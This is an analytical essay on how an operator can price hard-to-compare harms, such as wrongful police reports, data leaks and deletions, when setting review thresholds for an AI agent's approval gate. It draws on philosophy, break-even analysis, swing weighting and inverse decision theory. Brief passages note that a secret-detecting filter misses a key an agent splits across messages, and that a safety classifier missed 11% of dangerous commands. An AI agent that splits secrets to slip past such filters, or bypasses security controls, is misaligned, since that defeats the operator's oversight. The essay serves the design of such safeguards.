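The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options can't be ranked, even as equals. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. The two don't seem equally good either. If they were, the same legal career with slightly higher pay would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

The retailer's manager could have the same trouble. She can't say whether a wrongful arrest is worse than losing $50,000, and she still can't say if the loss rises to $50,500. If the two had been equally bad, the extra $500 would have made the loss worse than the arrest.

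When someone can't say which of two harms is worse, one explanation is that an answer exists but she doesn't know it, perhaps because she has never experienced one of them, such as being arrested. Another, which the philosopher John Broome defends, is that "worse" is a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after someone counts their hairs.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than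 Mozart, and so comparable with him. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument's weak point is that small steps can add up, just as removing grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, even though no single removal seems to make the difference.

The dispute matters because Chang thinks a choice is justified only if the options are comparable. If they are on a par, the manager may choose either. But the economist Amartya Sen's rule allows any option that isn't worse than another, so under it the manager could choose either option even if they were incomparable.

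Either way, she should choose consistently. Suppose that on Monday she refuses to pay $400 to remove a 1% chance of a wrongful arrest, and on Tuesday she pays $600 to remove the same chance for someone else. She can defend each decision on its own, but if she had paid on Monday and refused on Tuesday, she would have bought the same protection for $200 less. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about people who keep switching careers, and Chang answers that committing to one option creates a reason to stick with it. The retailer can commit by picking one price from the uncertain range and writing it into the gate.

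### When weighing is itself the wrong

Raz also says that most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to make the comparison is part of what it takes to be a companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, an article on public policy and trade disputes, distinguishes this kind of incommensurability from the mere lack of a metric. It argues that appeals to incommensurability have failed to persuade courts mainly because supporters of the idea overlook this difference.

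Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. A retailer's relationship with its customers is much less close than a marriage, so the retailer probably doesn't betray anyone by putting a price on harms to its customers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from the different ways people value things. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what they owed each person, rather than which was worth more. Anderson argues that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and an operator setting up an approval gate does have to. Still, it is useful for the retailer to ask what it owes people. It might owe anyone it accuses of a crime a human review of the evidence, whether or not the review pays for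 itself.

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, object to pricing lives in environmental policy, arguing that a life is not a commodity and that nobody can buy the right to kill someone at any price. Economists usually answer that the value of a statistical life (VSL) prices small risks, not lives. Ackerman and Heinzerling respond that a rule that lowers the risk for many people also saves some of their lives, and that pricing only the risk leaves those lives out.

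Adding a second sum for the lives would probably count the same benefit twice, since people who pay to reduce a risk of death are paying because they might die. But the objection does limit what the figure can be used for. The retailer can use a VSL of $14.2 million to decide how much to spend on safer advice, but not to justify causing a death whenever the profit exceeds that amount.

### Taboo trade-offs

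In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call weighing a life against money a taboo trade-off, an exchange of something ordinary for something people treat as sacred. In one experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged routine purchases, such as house cleaning and medical care, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, though libertarians showed little outrage at either.

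In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director called Robert. In half of the stories, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The stories also varied in what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The table shows average outrage, again out of seven.

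| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny, over other uses of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Other uses of the money, over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny, over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy, over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers thought better of Robert when he took a long time to choose between two children, but worse of him when he took a long time to choose between a child and money, even if he saved Johnny. They were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about the choice involving money than after reading about the two boys.

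These results explain why a memo that prices a wrongful arrest might embarrass the retailer if a newspaper got hold of it, but they don't show that the memo would be wrong. The $1 million could have bought equipment that saved other children, but the story didn't name any of those children, and readers might have judged Robert differently if it had.

The retailer can often describe its choice as one between two harms. If its reviewers are fully booked, each hour they spend checking police reports takes an hour away from stopping leaks of customers' addresses. The review formula requires only a ratio, so the retailer can ask how many leaked addresses are as bad as one false report. This comparison is less offensive than a dollar figure and, when time is short, more accurately describes what the retailer gives up to do a review.

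### Trade-offs that nobody names

Defenders of pricing have a strong reply to all these objections. Every policy trades one thing for another, and leaving out the price makes that trade-off harder to question without removing it. The retailer accepts some false reports if it lets its agent report customers, and more fraud if it forbids all reports. It also decides how much protection an innocent customer gets when it spends $500 a month on checks instead of $5,000.

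But making a trade-off doesn't show that the options were compared on a single scale. Someone who chooses law over music hasn't shown that law is the better career. Choices can also contradict each other. Suppose the retailer spends $100 for each false report it prevents in one country and $10,000 for each one in another. No single price explains both decisions, so it would be a mistake to say the retailer was using one.

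The inconsistency is still worth finding. Moving $10,000 from the second country to the first would prevent about 100 false reports instead of one, as long as cheap checks were still available in the first country. This would be an improvement whatever a false report is worth, even if it can't be given a price.

### Absolute priority

An operator that won't set a price on a harm could instead rank it absolutely above the others. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping," where even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another.

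Suppose the retailer decides that avoiding false police reports always takes priority over saving time and money. This could affect more actions than the retailer may expect, because even actions that don't directly involve the police could lead to a false report. A refund note that mentions "possible fraud" could reach a detective months later in a bundle of records, and a mistyped address could send officers to the wrong door. If each of the agent's actions has a one in 100 million chance of leading to a false report in ways like these, the retailer should expect one about every 830 years at 10,000 actions a month.

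Under absolute priority, any reduction in the chance of a false report is worth any amount of money. The retailer must review all 10,000 actions, which costs $30,000 a month, or $600 million for each false report prevented. Reviewers still miss half of the harmful actions, so refusing all 10,000 might be safer. But a customer who is refused a refund may lose her temper on the phone, and the employee who takes the call may report her to the police. The retailer must then choose between chances that differ in the eighth decimal place, a difference nobody can measure. Wages, refunds and waiting times would affect the choice only if the chances were exactly equal.

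The obvious repair is to ignore any chance below a cut-off, such as one in a million. The gate would then review an action with a chance of 1.1 in a million and run one with a chance of 0.9 in a million. A harm price of $6 million would give exactly the same gate, because

$3 ÷ (0.5 × $6 million) = 1 in a million

The cut-off therefore reintroduces a price, and an odd one, since it changes with the cost of a review. If a review cost $30 and the retailer kept the same cut-off, the equivalent price would be $60 million, although a false report would do no more harm than before.

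A cut-off for single actions also ignores small risks that add up. If each of the year's 120,000 actions had a 0.9 in a million chance of causing a false report, the retailer would review none of them and could expect one false report about every nine years. Applying the cut-off to the year's total chance would account for these risks, but that total is about 10%, so the retailer would again have to review every action.

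### Actions that the gate never approves

A prohibition avoids this problem if it applies to a kind of action. For example, a rule against e-mailing passwords outside the company stops only the e-mails in which the gate finds a password. A rule against doing anything that could lead to a leaked password would stop every e-mail, because any e-mail might contain a disguised password.

Deny rules, such as those in Claude Code and Docker's gate, work in the second way. They are well suited to blocking the sending of passwords or access keys to outsiders, because an agent rarely has a good reason to do this, so the operator loses little by forbidding it.

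However, an absolute ban on sending secrets may still let some out, because the gate can stop only what it detects. A filter that looks for text formatted like an access key will miss a key the agent has split between two messages. A classifier can look at what a message means, but the one in Claude Code's auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

A stricter filter catches more secrets but also blocks more harmless e-mails, so the operator still has to trade leaks against blocked e-mails. If the operator blocks every e-mail with at least a 1% chance of containing a secret, and each harmless e-mail blocked costs $5, the operator is treating a leak as if it cost about $500.

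Unlike the invented tip to the Philadelphia police, many reports of suspected fraud are true, and a deny rule would stop those too.

The retailer could instead put every police report under an ask rule, which would meet the duty to have a person look at the evidence. The review cost is modest if the agent makes 20 reports a month. But at a catch rate of 0.5, half of the false reports would still go out. If the retailer adds an ask rule for every harm it finds unthinkable, the extra prompts may also make reviewers less careful with every prompt.

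### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how large a harm must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. American agencies often use it for benefits they can't quantify, as Sunstein observed in *Nonquantifiable* (2013). Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way for analysts to help with decisions that ultimately rest on a political value judgement.

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes to report 20 customers a month for fraud, and one of them is innocent. Each genuine report is worth $200 in recovered goods and prevented fraud. A lawyer can review a report in ten minutes, which costs $25 and catches half of the false ones. If an employee first investigates for an hour, the cost rises to $61 and together they catch 90%. For simplicity, assume that they never stop a genuine report.

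| Policy | Monthly gain before counting harm to the innocent | False reports a month | Best if a false report does harm worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without review | $3,800 | 1 | under $1,000 |
| Lawyer's review | $3,300 | 0.5 | $1,000 to $1,800 |
| Investigation and lawyer's review | $2,580 | 0.1 | $1,800 to $25,800 |
| Never report anyone | $0 | 0 | over $25,800 |

The retailer can now choose the right row without setting an exact price. If one false report in five leads to an arrest and the others do no harm, the investigation is the best policy when a wrongful arrest is as bad as losing between $9,000 and $129,000. Lost wages and legal fees might make up $4,000 of the harm, so the fear, humiliation and lasting suspicion would have to be as bad as losing at least another $5,000 to reach the lower limit.

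The manager who couldn't rank a wrongful arrest against $50,000 may be sure how it compares with both of these limits. If so, her uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If she is also unsure how it compares with $129,000, she can defend either the investigation or the ban.

The method works best when the analyst knows a lower or upper limit for the harm. Sunstein (2014) makes the main case for it in *The Limits of Quantification* and suggests the VSL as an upper limit for many harms short of death. For a wrongful arrest, that limit of $14.2 million is too far above $129,000 to help.

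Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that the limits used in break-even analysis are reliable. Agencies turn to this method when they know too little to make an estimate, so it may be optimistic to expect them to judge the highest and lowest plausible values. He worries most about unlikely disasters, because a harm that is probably well below the break-even point may still have a small chance of being far above it.

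Suppose, for example, that the retailer puts the harm of a false police report at $12,000, well within the range for an investigation. It then realises that one false report in 1,000 might end with the police shooting someone dead. At the standard VSL, that adds $14,200, which brings the total to $26,200 and makes the ban the better policy.

Farber also distrusts the figures that analysts borrow for comparison. An American analysis of rules on prison rape valued the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. He points out that these figures imply someone would accept a 1-in-100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 in extra pay, and he sees no reason to believe it. If the retailer used these figures to judge how bad a wrongful arrest is, its estimate would be no more reliable than the figures themselves.

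Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it takes effort away from measuring the benefits. The retailer can't measure humiliation, but it can review old cases and count how many of the people it reported were innocent. If one in 100 were innocent instead of one in 20, the investigation would be the best policy only if a wrongful arrest were worse than losing $45,000, which is close to the amount the manager couldn't judge.

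## Asking stakeholders how much each harm weighs

If the manager can't compare a wrongful arrest with $50,000, the retailer can ask a group of people to compare a false police report with harms that already have a price, such as the $5,000 deletion. The standard method comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* explains the steps for officials.

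### From a list of harms to a price

Suppose the retailer brings together five managers and five customers. They first list the harms and remove any overlap. For example, they drop "damage to reputation" because the harm of a leak already includes losing customers. According to the manual, people often notice overlap during scoring, when they can't score one item without referring back to another.

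The panel then sets the best and worst level of each harm and scores the levels between them on a scale from 0 to 100. If the worst case is a leak of 500 records, a leak of 50 might score 20 rather than 10, because the retailer needs a lawyer for a leak of any size.

Next, each person imagines every harm at its best level and picks the one they would least like to see move to its worst. That move gets a swing weight of 100, and a move half as bad gets 50. The manual recommends that people write down their weights without discussion, reveal them together and hear from whoever gave the highest and lowest weights. A smaller group, often the most senior people, then decides the final weights, though the retailer takes the average instead.

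| Harm | Best level | Worst level | Average swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked customer file | No leak | A stranger receives 500 customers' records | 100 |
| False police report | No report | The police receive a report on an innocent customer, with a one-in-five chance of arrest | 60 |
| Deleted order data | No deletion | A deletion that costs $5,000 | 10 |

A swing weight applies to a particular change, not to a kind of harm in general. In the manual's example, someone cares about the price of a car, but the five on their shortlist differ by only £200, so price should get a low weight.

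Since 10 points correspond to $5,000, each point is worth $500. The false report is therefore priced at 60 × $500 = $30,000, and its review threshold is

p* = $3 ÷ (0.5 × $30,000) = 0.02%

This fills the last gap in the retailer's original table. The price also affects whether the agent should report anyone at all. When one in 20 proposed reports was false, banning the reports was the best policy if a false report did more than $25,800 of harm. At $30,000, the retailer should therefore ban them. If the weight had been 51 instead of 60, the retailer should have allowed them after an investigation and a lawyer's review.

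### When the weights can be added

If an incident involves several harms, the usual formula adds them up:

total harm = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Here w is the swing weight of each harm and s is its score, as a fraction of the worst level.

The manual says that this sum is valid if people can score each harm without knowing the levels of the others, a condition called mutual preference independence. Preferences for wine violate this condition if they depend on the main course. But *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some papers rely on this condition alone, without the assumptions about strength of preference. Without those assumptions, calling one swing six times as bad as another means little.

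An approval gate also deals in chances of harm, so the formula needs a stricter condition, additive independence. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, gives a test that uses two lotteries. In the retailer's version, a coin toss decides what happens:

- Heads brings both a deletion and a false police report, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings the deletion, and tails brings the false report.

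Each harm has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so adding the weights is valid only if people don't mind which lottery they face. The panel might well mind, because the deleted data could include the order history that would clear the accused customer.

*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions under which the formula must be either additive or multiplicative. One of them is utility independence, meaning that people's preferences among gambles on one harm don't depend on the level of the others. To choose between the two forms, the analyst scales the weights so that all the harms together, at their worst, count as 1. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) explains that the additive form applies if the weights then sum to 1, and the multiplicative form if they don't.

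Suppose the panel thinks that a deletion and a false report together are as bad as the leak, which is 100 points, although their separate weights sum to only 70. On the new scale the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and the total harm H comes from

1 + K × H = (1 + K × 0.1 × s₁) × (1 + K × 0.6 × s₂)

K measures how the harms interact. Setting both scores and H to 1 gives K = 5. A positive K means the two harms make each other worse, while a negative K would mean they are less bad together than the sum of each on its own.

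The price of a false report on its own is still $30,000. But deleting the data of a customer the agent has already reported adds 40 points of harm, or $20,000, so the threshold for that deletion falls from 0.12% to 0.03%. The retailer can keep the simple sum for actions that risk only one harm at a time.

The panel can test the finished formula on pairs of incidents. Keeney describes an early example, in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. They built a formula from each pilot's answers, compared its choices with the pilot's own in 40 pairs of situations, and considered the match satisfactory.

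### A ranking of 20 drugs

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) used swing weights to rank 20 drugs, including alcohol and tobacco. At a one-day meeting, experts scored each drug on 16 harms, nine to users and seven to other people. The worst drug for each harm scored 100, and 0 meant no harm.

The experts then compared the swings from 0 to 100. Among physical harms to users, they gave a weight of 100 to deaths from the consequences of drug use, such as road accidents and lung cancer, and 80 to deaths from the drug's own toxicity. After they compared the largest swings across groups of harms, a computer rescaled all 16 weights to sum to 100, which changed those two weights to 6.4 and 5.1. The largest weights went to economic cost (12.8), injury to others (11.5) and crime (10.2).

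| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

The totals had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classification in Britain.

In an earlier ranking, published in 2007, Nutt and his co-authors rated nine harms from 0 to 3 and took a plain average. Critics objected to the choice of harms and the lack of weights, and the 2010 study was a response. The new method also separated the drugs more clearly. The most harmful drug scored about 14 times as high as the least harmful, compared with just over three times in 2007.

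The weights are still judgements that nobody can check against data. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the result holds even when the weights change a lot. Crack overtakes alcohol only if the combined weight of harms to users rises from 46 to nearly 70. Some of the scores can be checked, and for five drugs the experts' lethality scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with death statistics.

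The scores for harm to others partly reflect how many people use each drug, which is a more serious problem for anyone copying the method. Alcohol's lead therefore doesn't show that a typical drinker does more harm than a typical heroin user. The retailer has to ask about a single incident, because p in the review formula already accounts for how often incidents happen. If the panel gives leaks a high weight because they seem common, the gate will count their frequency twice.

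### Ratings, pairwise comparisons and choices

Swing weighting requires a meeting and some patience, so many surveys ask people to rate each harm instead. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate the seriousness of various failures from 1 to 5. Bypassing a security control averaged 4.24, exposing information 4.14, and asking for permission unnecessarily 1.93.

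The order is plausible, but the ratings can't be used as prices, because a five-point scale can't show that one harm is thousands of times worse than another. Taken as ratios, the ratings make a leak only 2.1 times as bad as a needless question. If the question costs $3, the leak costs $6.40, and the retailer would review an e-mail only if it had at least a 93% chance of causing a leak.

The ratings may also mix severity with the chance of catching a failure. Mittal and colleagues found that people rated failures as more severe when they expected them to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The retailer's formula already accounts for the chance of catching a failure in a separate term, the catch rate.

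Defining each level of the scale by example outcomes helps only if the outcomes at each level are equally bad. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They defined the top level, "catastrophic", as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Those thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death, while the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million. At the "substantial" level, the upper limits of 99 casualties and $100 million imply about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels might not be equivalent across harms, and say they used the best scale they could find. The five risks rated most severe had average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49, so the survey barely distinguishes them.

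*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of severity, which avoids implying false distances between harms. That is safer when the data are poor, but setting a threshold requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another. If the retailer gave its three harms 3, 2 and 1 points by rank, the false report would count as twice as bad as the deletion and cost $10,000, even if the panel thought the gap between them was much larger or smaller.

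In the analytic hierarchy process, stakeholders compare two harms at a time and rate how many times worse one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equally bad) to 9 (far worse). A computer turns the answers into weights and flags contradictions. The scale itself can cause contradictions. If a stakeholder rates a leak as twice as bad as a false report, and a false report as six times as bad as a deletion, then a leak should be 12 times as bad as a deletion, but the highest possible answer is 9.

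A discrete choice survey infers weights from the choices respondents make between policies. Respondents might choose between a policy that leads to two false reports and ten deletions a year and one that leads to one false report and 16 deletions. If they split evenly, one false report is about as bad as six deletions, or $30,000. Real surveys vary the numbers over many questions and estimate the weights statistically. This method suits a large group of customers who would never attend a workshop, but it needs far more respondents than a panel does.

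Answers are more credible when people have money at stake. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment with 610 people on a simulated shopping site that offered AI personalisation. Participants stated how much they would pay for a label showing whether an AI system handled their data safely, under rules that rewarded honest answers. On average, they offered slightly more than the theoretically optimal amount. Researchers cannot run this kind of experiment with a wrongful arrest.

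*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people about their privacy concerns and willingness to pay for a range of everyday tasks they might give an agent. The answers can show whether worried people would pay less for an agent, but not how much privacy they would trade for a given saving.

### How weights go wrong

People who don't know the theory often judge how important a harm sounds and ignore the range. "False police report" sounds as grave whether the card describes an arrest or a report with a one-in-five chance of one. If the panel had an arrest in mind when it gave 60 points, $30,000 is the price of an arrest. In that case, the average false report costs only $6,000, and the retailer should allow reports after an investigation. The retailer could test for this by showing the two descriptions to separate groups. If both groups give the same weight, they are ignoring the range.

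Splitting a harm into parts tends to raise its total weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988), people weighed the same three objectives, described by three to six attributes. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect was somewhat smaller with methods in which people judge whole options, as they do in a discrete choice survey.

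In a later experiment on the regulation of a lake and river system, most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents weighted an issue in proportion to the number of parts it had. If the retailer's panel did this, listing a false report as "lost income" and "humiliation" would double its weight to 120 and its price to $60,000. Anyone who wanted the reports banned could bring that about by splitting the harm into more parts. The retailer can't correct for this with a standard discount, because *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting could also lower a weight.

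Anchoring biases the weights in a more predictable direction. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people seem to start from equal weights and adjust them too little, which leaves the final weights too close together.

The retailer's panel shows signs of this. It rated the leak ten times as bad as the deletion, but their prices, $80,000 and $5,000, differ by a factor of 16. If each stated weight is a blend of the panel's true weight and an equal share, the equal share would need to make up only 7% of the blend to explain the gap. Removing it raises the price of a false report from $30,000 to about $47,000. Using the leak instead of the deletion to convert points to dollars gives a similar price, $48,000. The threshold would then be about 0.013%. The $80,000 is uncertain, though, so the panel may have been right about the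 leak. Small harms are a poor basis for pricing large ones, because a slight error in a weight of 10 has a big effect on every other price.

### Managers and customers

The manual calls the choice of whose preferences count "ultimately political", and suggests the informed preferences of people as a whole as a broadly satisfactory standard. But its procedure often leaves the final weights to senior staff. For an AI agent, those staff would be weighing harms they are unlikely to suffer. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, but developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them.

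Experience changes people's answers too. Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe than users who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible. Perhaps they had learned to cope with it, or had met only mild cases. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had experienced it, and the survey covered people who use agents, not outsiders whom an agent might harm. The retailer should try to ask someone whom a shop has wrongly accused. People without that experience may overlook the less visible damage, since *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people tend to give more weight to immediate, tangible threats than to psychological or institutional ones.

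The retailer's average also hides a disagreement. Suppose all ten people gave the leak 100 and the deletion 10, but the five managers gave the false report 20 and the five customers gave it 100.

| | Weight | Price of a false report | Review threshold | Best policy if one report in 20 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 20 | $10,000 | 0.06% | Investigation and lawyer's review |
| Customers | 100 | $50,000 | 0.012% | Never report anyone |
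| Average | 60 | $30,000 | 0.02% | Never report anyone |

Nobody on the panel thinks a false report costs $30,000. That figure depends on how many people the retailer invited from each side and which kind of average it used. The geometric mean, which is common for ratios, gives a weight of 45 and a price of about $22,000, and the managers' policy then ranks first. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that averages don't describe individuals and tend towards even weights. If one person weighs two harms at 90 to 10 and another weighs them at 10 to 90, the average is 50 to 50, which would suggest that they consider the harms equally bad.

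Some people may refuse to give a weight, for the reasons of principle described earlier. Dropping them from the average is a mistake because it ignores the people who object most. If two of the five customers refuse and the retailer leaves them out, the average weight falls from 60 to 50, the price falls to $25,000, and the retailer allows the reports despite their objections.

The retailer could instead ask the two customers whether there is any policy they could accept. The manual allows a minimum standard, and an option that fails it is ruled out no matter how well it does otherwise. If the customers insist that someone investigate before the agent reports anyone, the panel can drop the options that don't include an investigation and compare the two that remain.

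When people can't agree on weights, the manual advises continuing the analysis with two or more sets, because people may still agree on what to do. Better evidence can make such agreement more likely. If the retailer improved the agent until only one proposed report in 100 was false, an investigation and a lawyer's review would be the best policy at any price from $9,000 to $137,000. The managers and the customers would choose the same policy, even though one group's price would still be five times the other's.

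## What existing approval policies imply about the price of harm

The panel's $30,000 figure for a false police report came from asking people what they thought. The retailer can also infer harm prices from its existing approval rules, because each rule saves money only if the harm costs more, or less, than a certain amount. A rule's implied valuation is the harm price at which that rule would be the cheapest policy.

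### The threshold formula in reverse

The review threshold is c / (d × L). If a company reviews actions down to a probability of harm p and lets less risky ones run, it is acting as if

L = c ÷ (d × p)

Suppose a manager sends a $50 refund to a reviewer whenever the chance of a mistake is at least 6%. If a review costs $3 and catches half of mistakes, her policy implies a price of $100 for a wrong refund. Either she counts some harm besides the lost $50, such as encouraging false claims, or she reviews too many refunds.

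Most rules have no such cut-off. An ask rule covers every action of a kind, so it implies only a minimum price of harm, and an allow rule implies only a maximum.

Take a company whose programming agent asks for approval before every command. A ten-second prompt costs 16.7 cents at $60 an hour. Assume that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Prompting then pays only if

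L > $0.167 ÷ (0.136 × 0.0001) = about $12,300

This applies break-even analysis to an existing rule. The retailer's $5,000 deletion wouldn't justify the prompts. Adding the earlier $1.50 for interruption and waiting raises the minimum harm that would justify them to about $123,000. Without that $1.50, a danger rate of one in 1,000 lowers the minimum to $1,230.

The company may never have had $12,300 in mind. If its managers believe that people catch every dangerous command, the same calculation gives $1,670. The formula estimates the price the managers put on the harm if we use their own beliefs about p and d, while the true values give the price at which the rule is worth keeping.

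### Two rules for one leak

Now suppose the retailer has two agents that e-mail the same file of 500 customer records, and that different departments wrote their rules.

| | Support agent | Warehouse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A person reviews every e-mail | Every e-mail runs |
| Leaks without review | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Implied price of a leak | At least $180,000 | At most $12,000 |

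No single price is consistent with both rules. Whatever a leak costs, 1,000 reviews would prevent 15 times as many leaks if they were moved from the support agent to the warehouse agent. At the middle price of $80,000, the warehouse e-mails are worth reviewing and the support e-mails aren't, so both departments' rules are the reverse of what they should be.

Before changing the rules, the retailer should check that a review costs the same and works equally well in both places. The rules would be consistent if each warehouse review cost at least $45, perhaps because it holds up a lorry, or if warehouse reviewers caught only 3% of the bad addresses.

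### Learning from close decisions

Inferring someone's costs from their decisions is called inverse decision theory. Earlier researchers applied it to doctors' treatment choices. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it needs in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*.

The main example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An observer knows whether the doctor treated each patient and how likely that patient was to be having a heart attack, given what the doctor could see. A doctor who minimises expected loss will treat everyone above a certain probability. If that cut-off is 20%, the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment.

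Clear cases don't help to find the cut-off. If every patient either certainly is or certainly isn't having a heart attack, all competent doctors make the same choices, however they weigh the two errors. The cut-off could then lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably locate it, however many decisions it uses. The retailer would likewise learn nothing about its cut-off from a year of approving $5 vouchers and blocking the agent from posting the whole customer database online. It would learn much more from the requests that managers argued about.

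Suppose the observer wants to place the cut-off within some margin of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of decisions needed is at most

m = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ b

Here b is the share of cases within the margin just above the cut-off, and at least as many cases fall within the margin just below it. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If 5% of refunds fall within a percentage point above the cut-off and another 5% within a percentage point below it, 74 decisions are enough. If each share is only 0.1%, about 3,700 are needed.

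An error of one percentage point in the cut-off matters little for refunds, where a cut-off between 11% and 13% implies a price between $46 and $55. For deletions, where the cut-off is 0.12%, the retailer would know only that the price is above about $540. To price deletions about as precisely as refunds, it would need to set the cut-off to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which requires equally fine estimates of each deletion's risk. The method therefore works worst for rare and serious harms, which the retailer most needs help with.

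### Decision-makers who ignore some of the evidence

People rarely use all the information they have. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still recover a person's exact trade-off if that person ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest.

Suppose a manager reviews refunds only for accounts less than 30 days old and ignores the order history. To work out what price she puts on a wrong refund, the retailer should check how often refunds are wrong for accounts about 30 days old. If 12% are, she is pricing a wrong $50 refund at $50. Her choices would look erratic if the retailer judged them against its best estimate for each refund.

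If the retailer doesn't know what she looks at, it has to infer that too. This requires many more of her decisions, and the number can grow with the square of the precision required. If the retailer knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, it can't determine the prices exactly even with unlimited data, because slightly different prices could explain the same decisions equally well.

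The same method can test whether someone treats two groups alike. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's cut-off separately for patients with and without insurance. At the retailer, managers might send a fraud report about a new customer to a lawyer if it has at least a 4% chance of being false, but use a 1% cut-off for a customer of ten years' standing. They would then be treating a false accusation against the long-standing customer as four times as bad, which few of them would defend if asked.

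All these results assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker is trying to minimise expected loss, though Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people often aren't.

### The ratios built into eight models

Language models can also have an implied price, and experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju on hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films yield one for each of the eight models tested. Each case came with a statement of accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a separate check.

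A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time, which the researchers found by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates. If an escalated case always ends correctly, the implied ratio of error cost to review cost is

R = 1 ÷ (1 − threshold)

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
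| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much. The two models at the bottom have no finite ratio. Their fitted lines imply that they would pass most cases to a person even if the prediction were certain to be right. Reviewing such a case prevents no error, so no error cost, however high, could justify the review. These models may have discounted the stated accuracy or given no weight to the cost of a review, or a straight line may describe their behaviour badly.

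High ratios are also imprecise. Raising the threshold from 53% to 54% hardly changes the ratio, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100.

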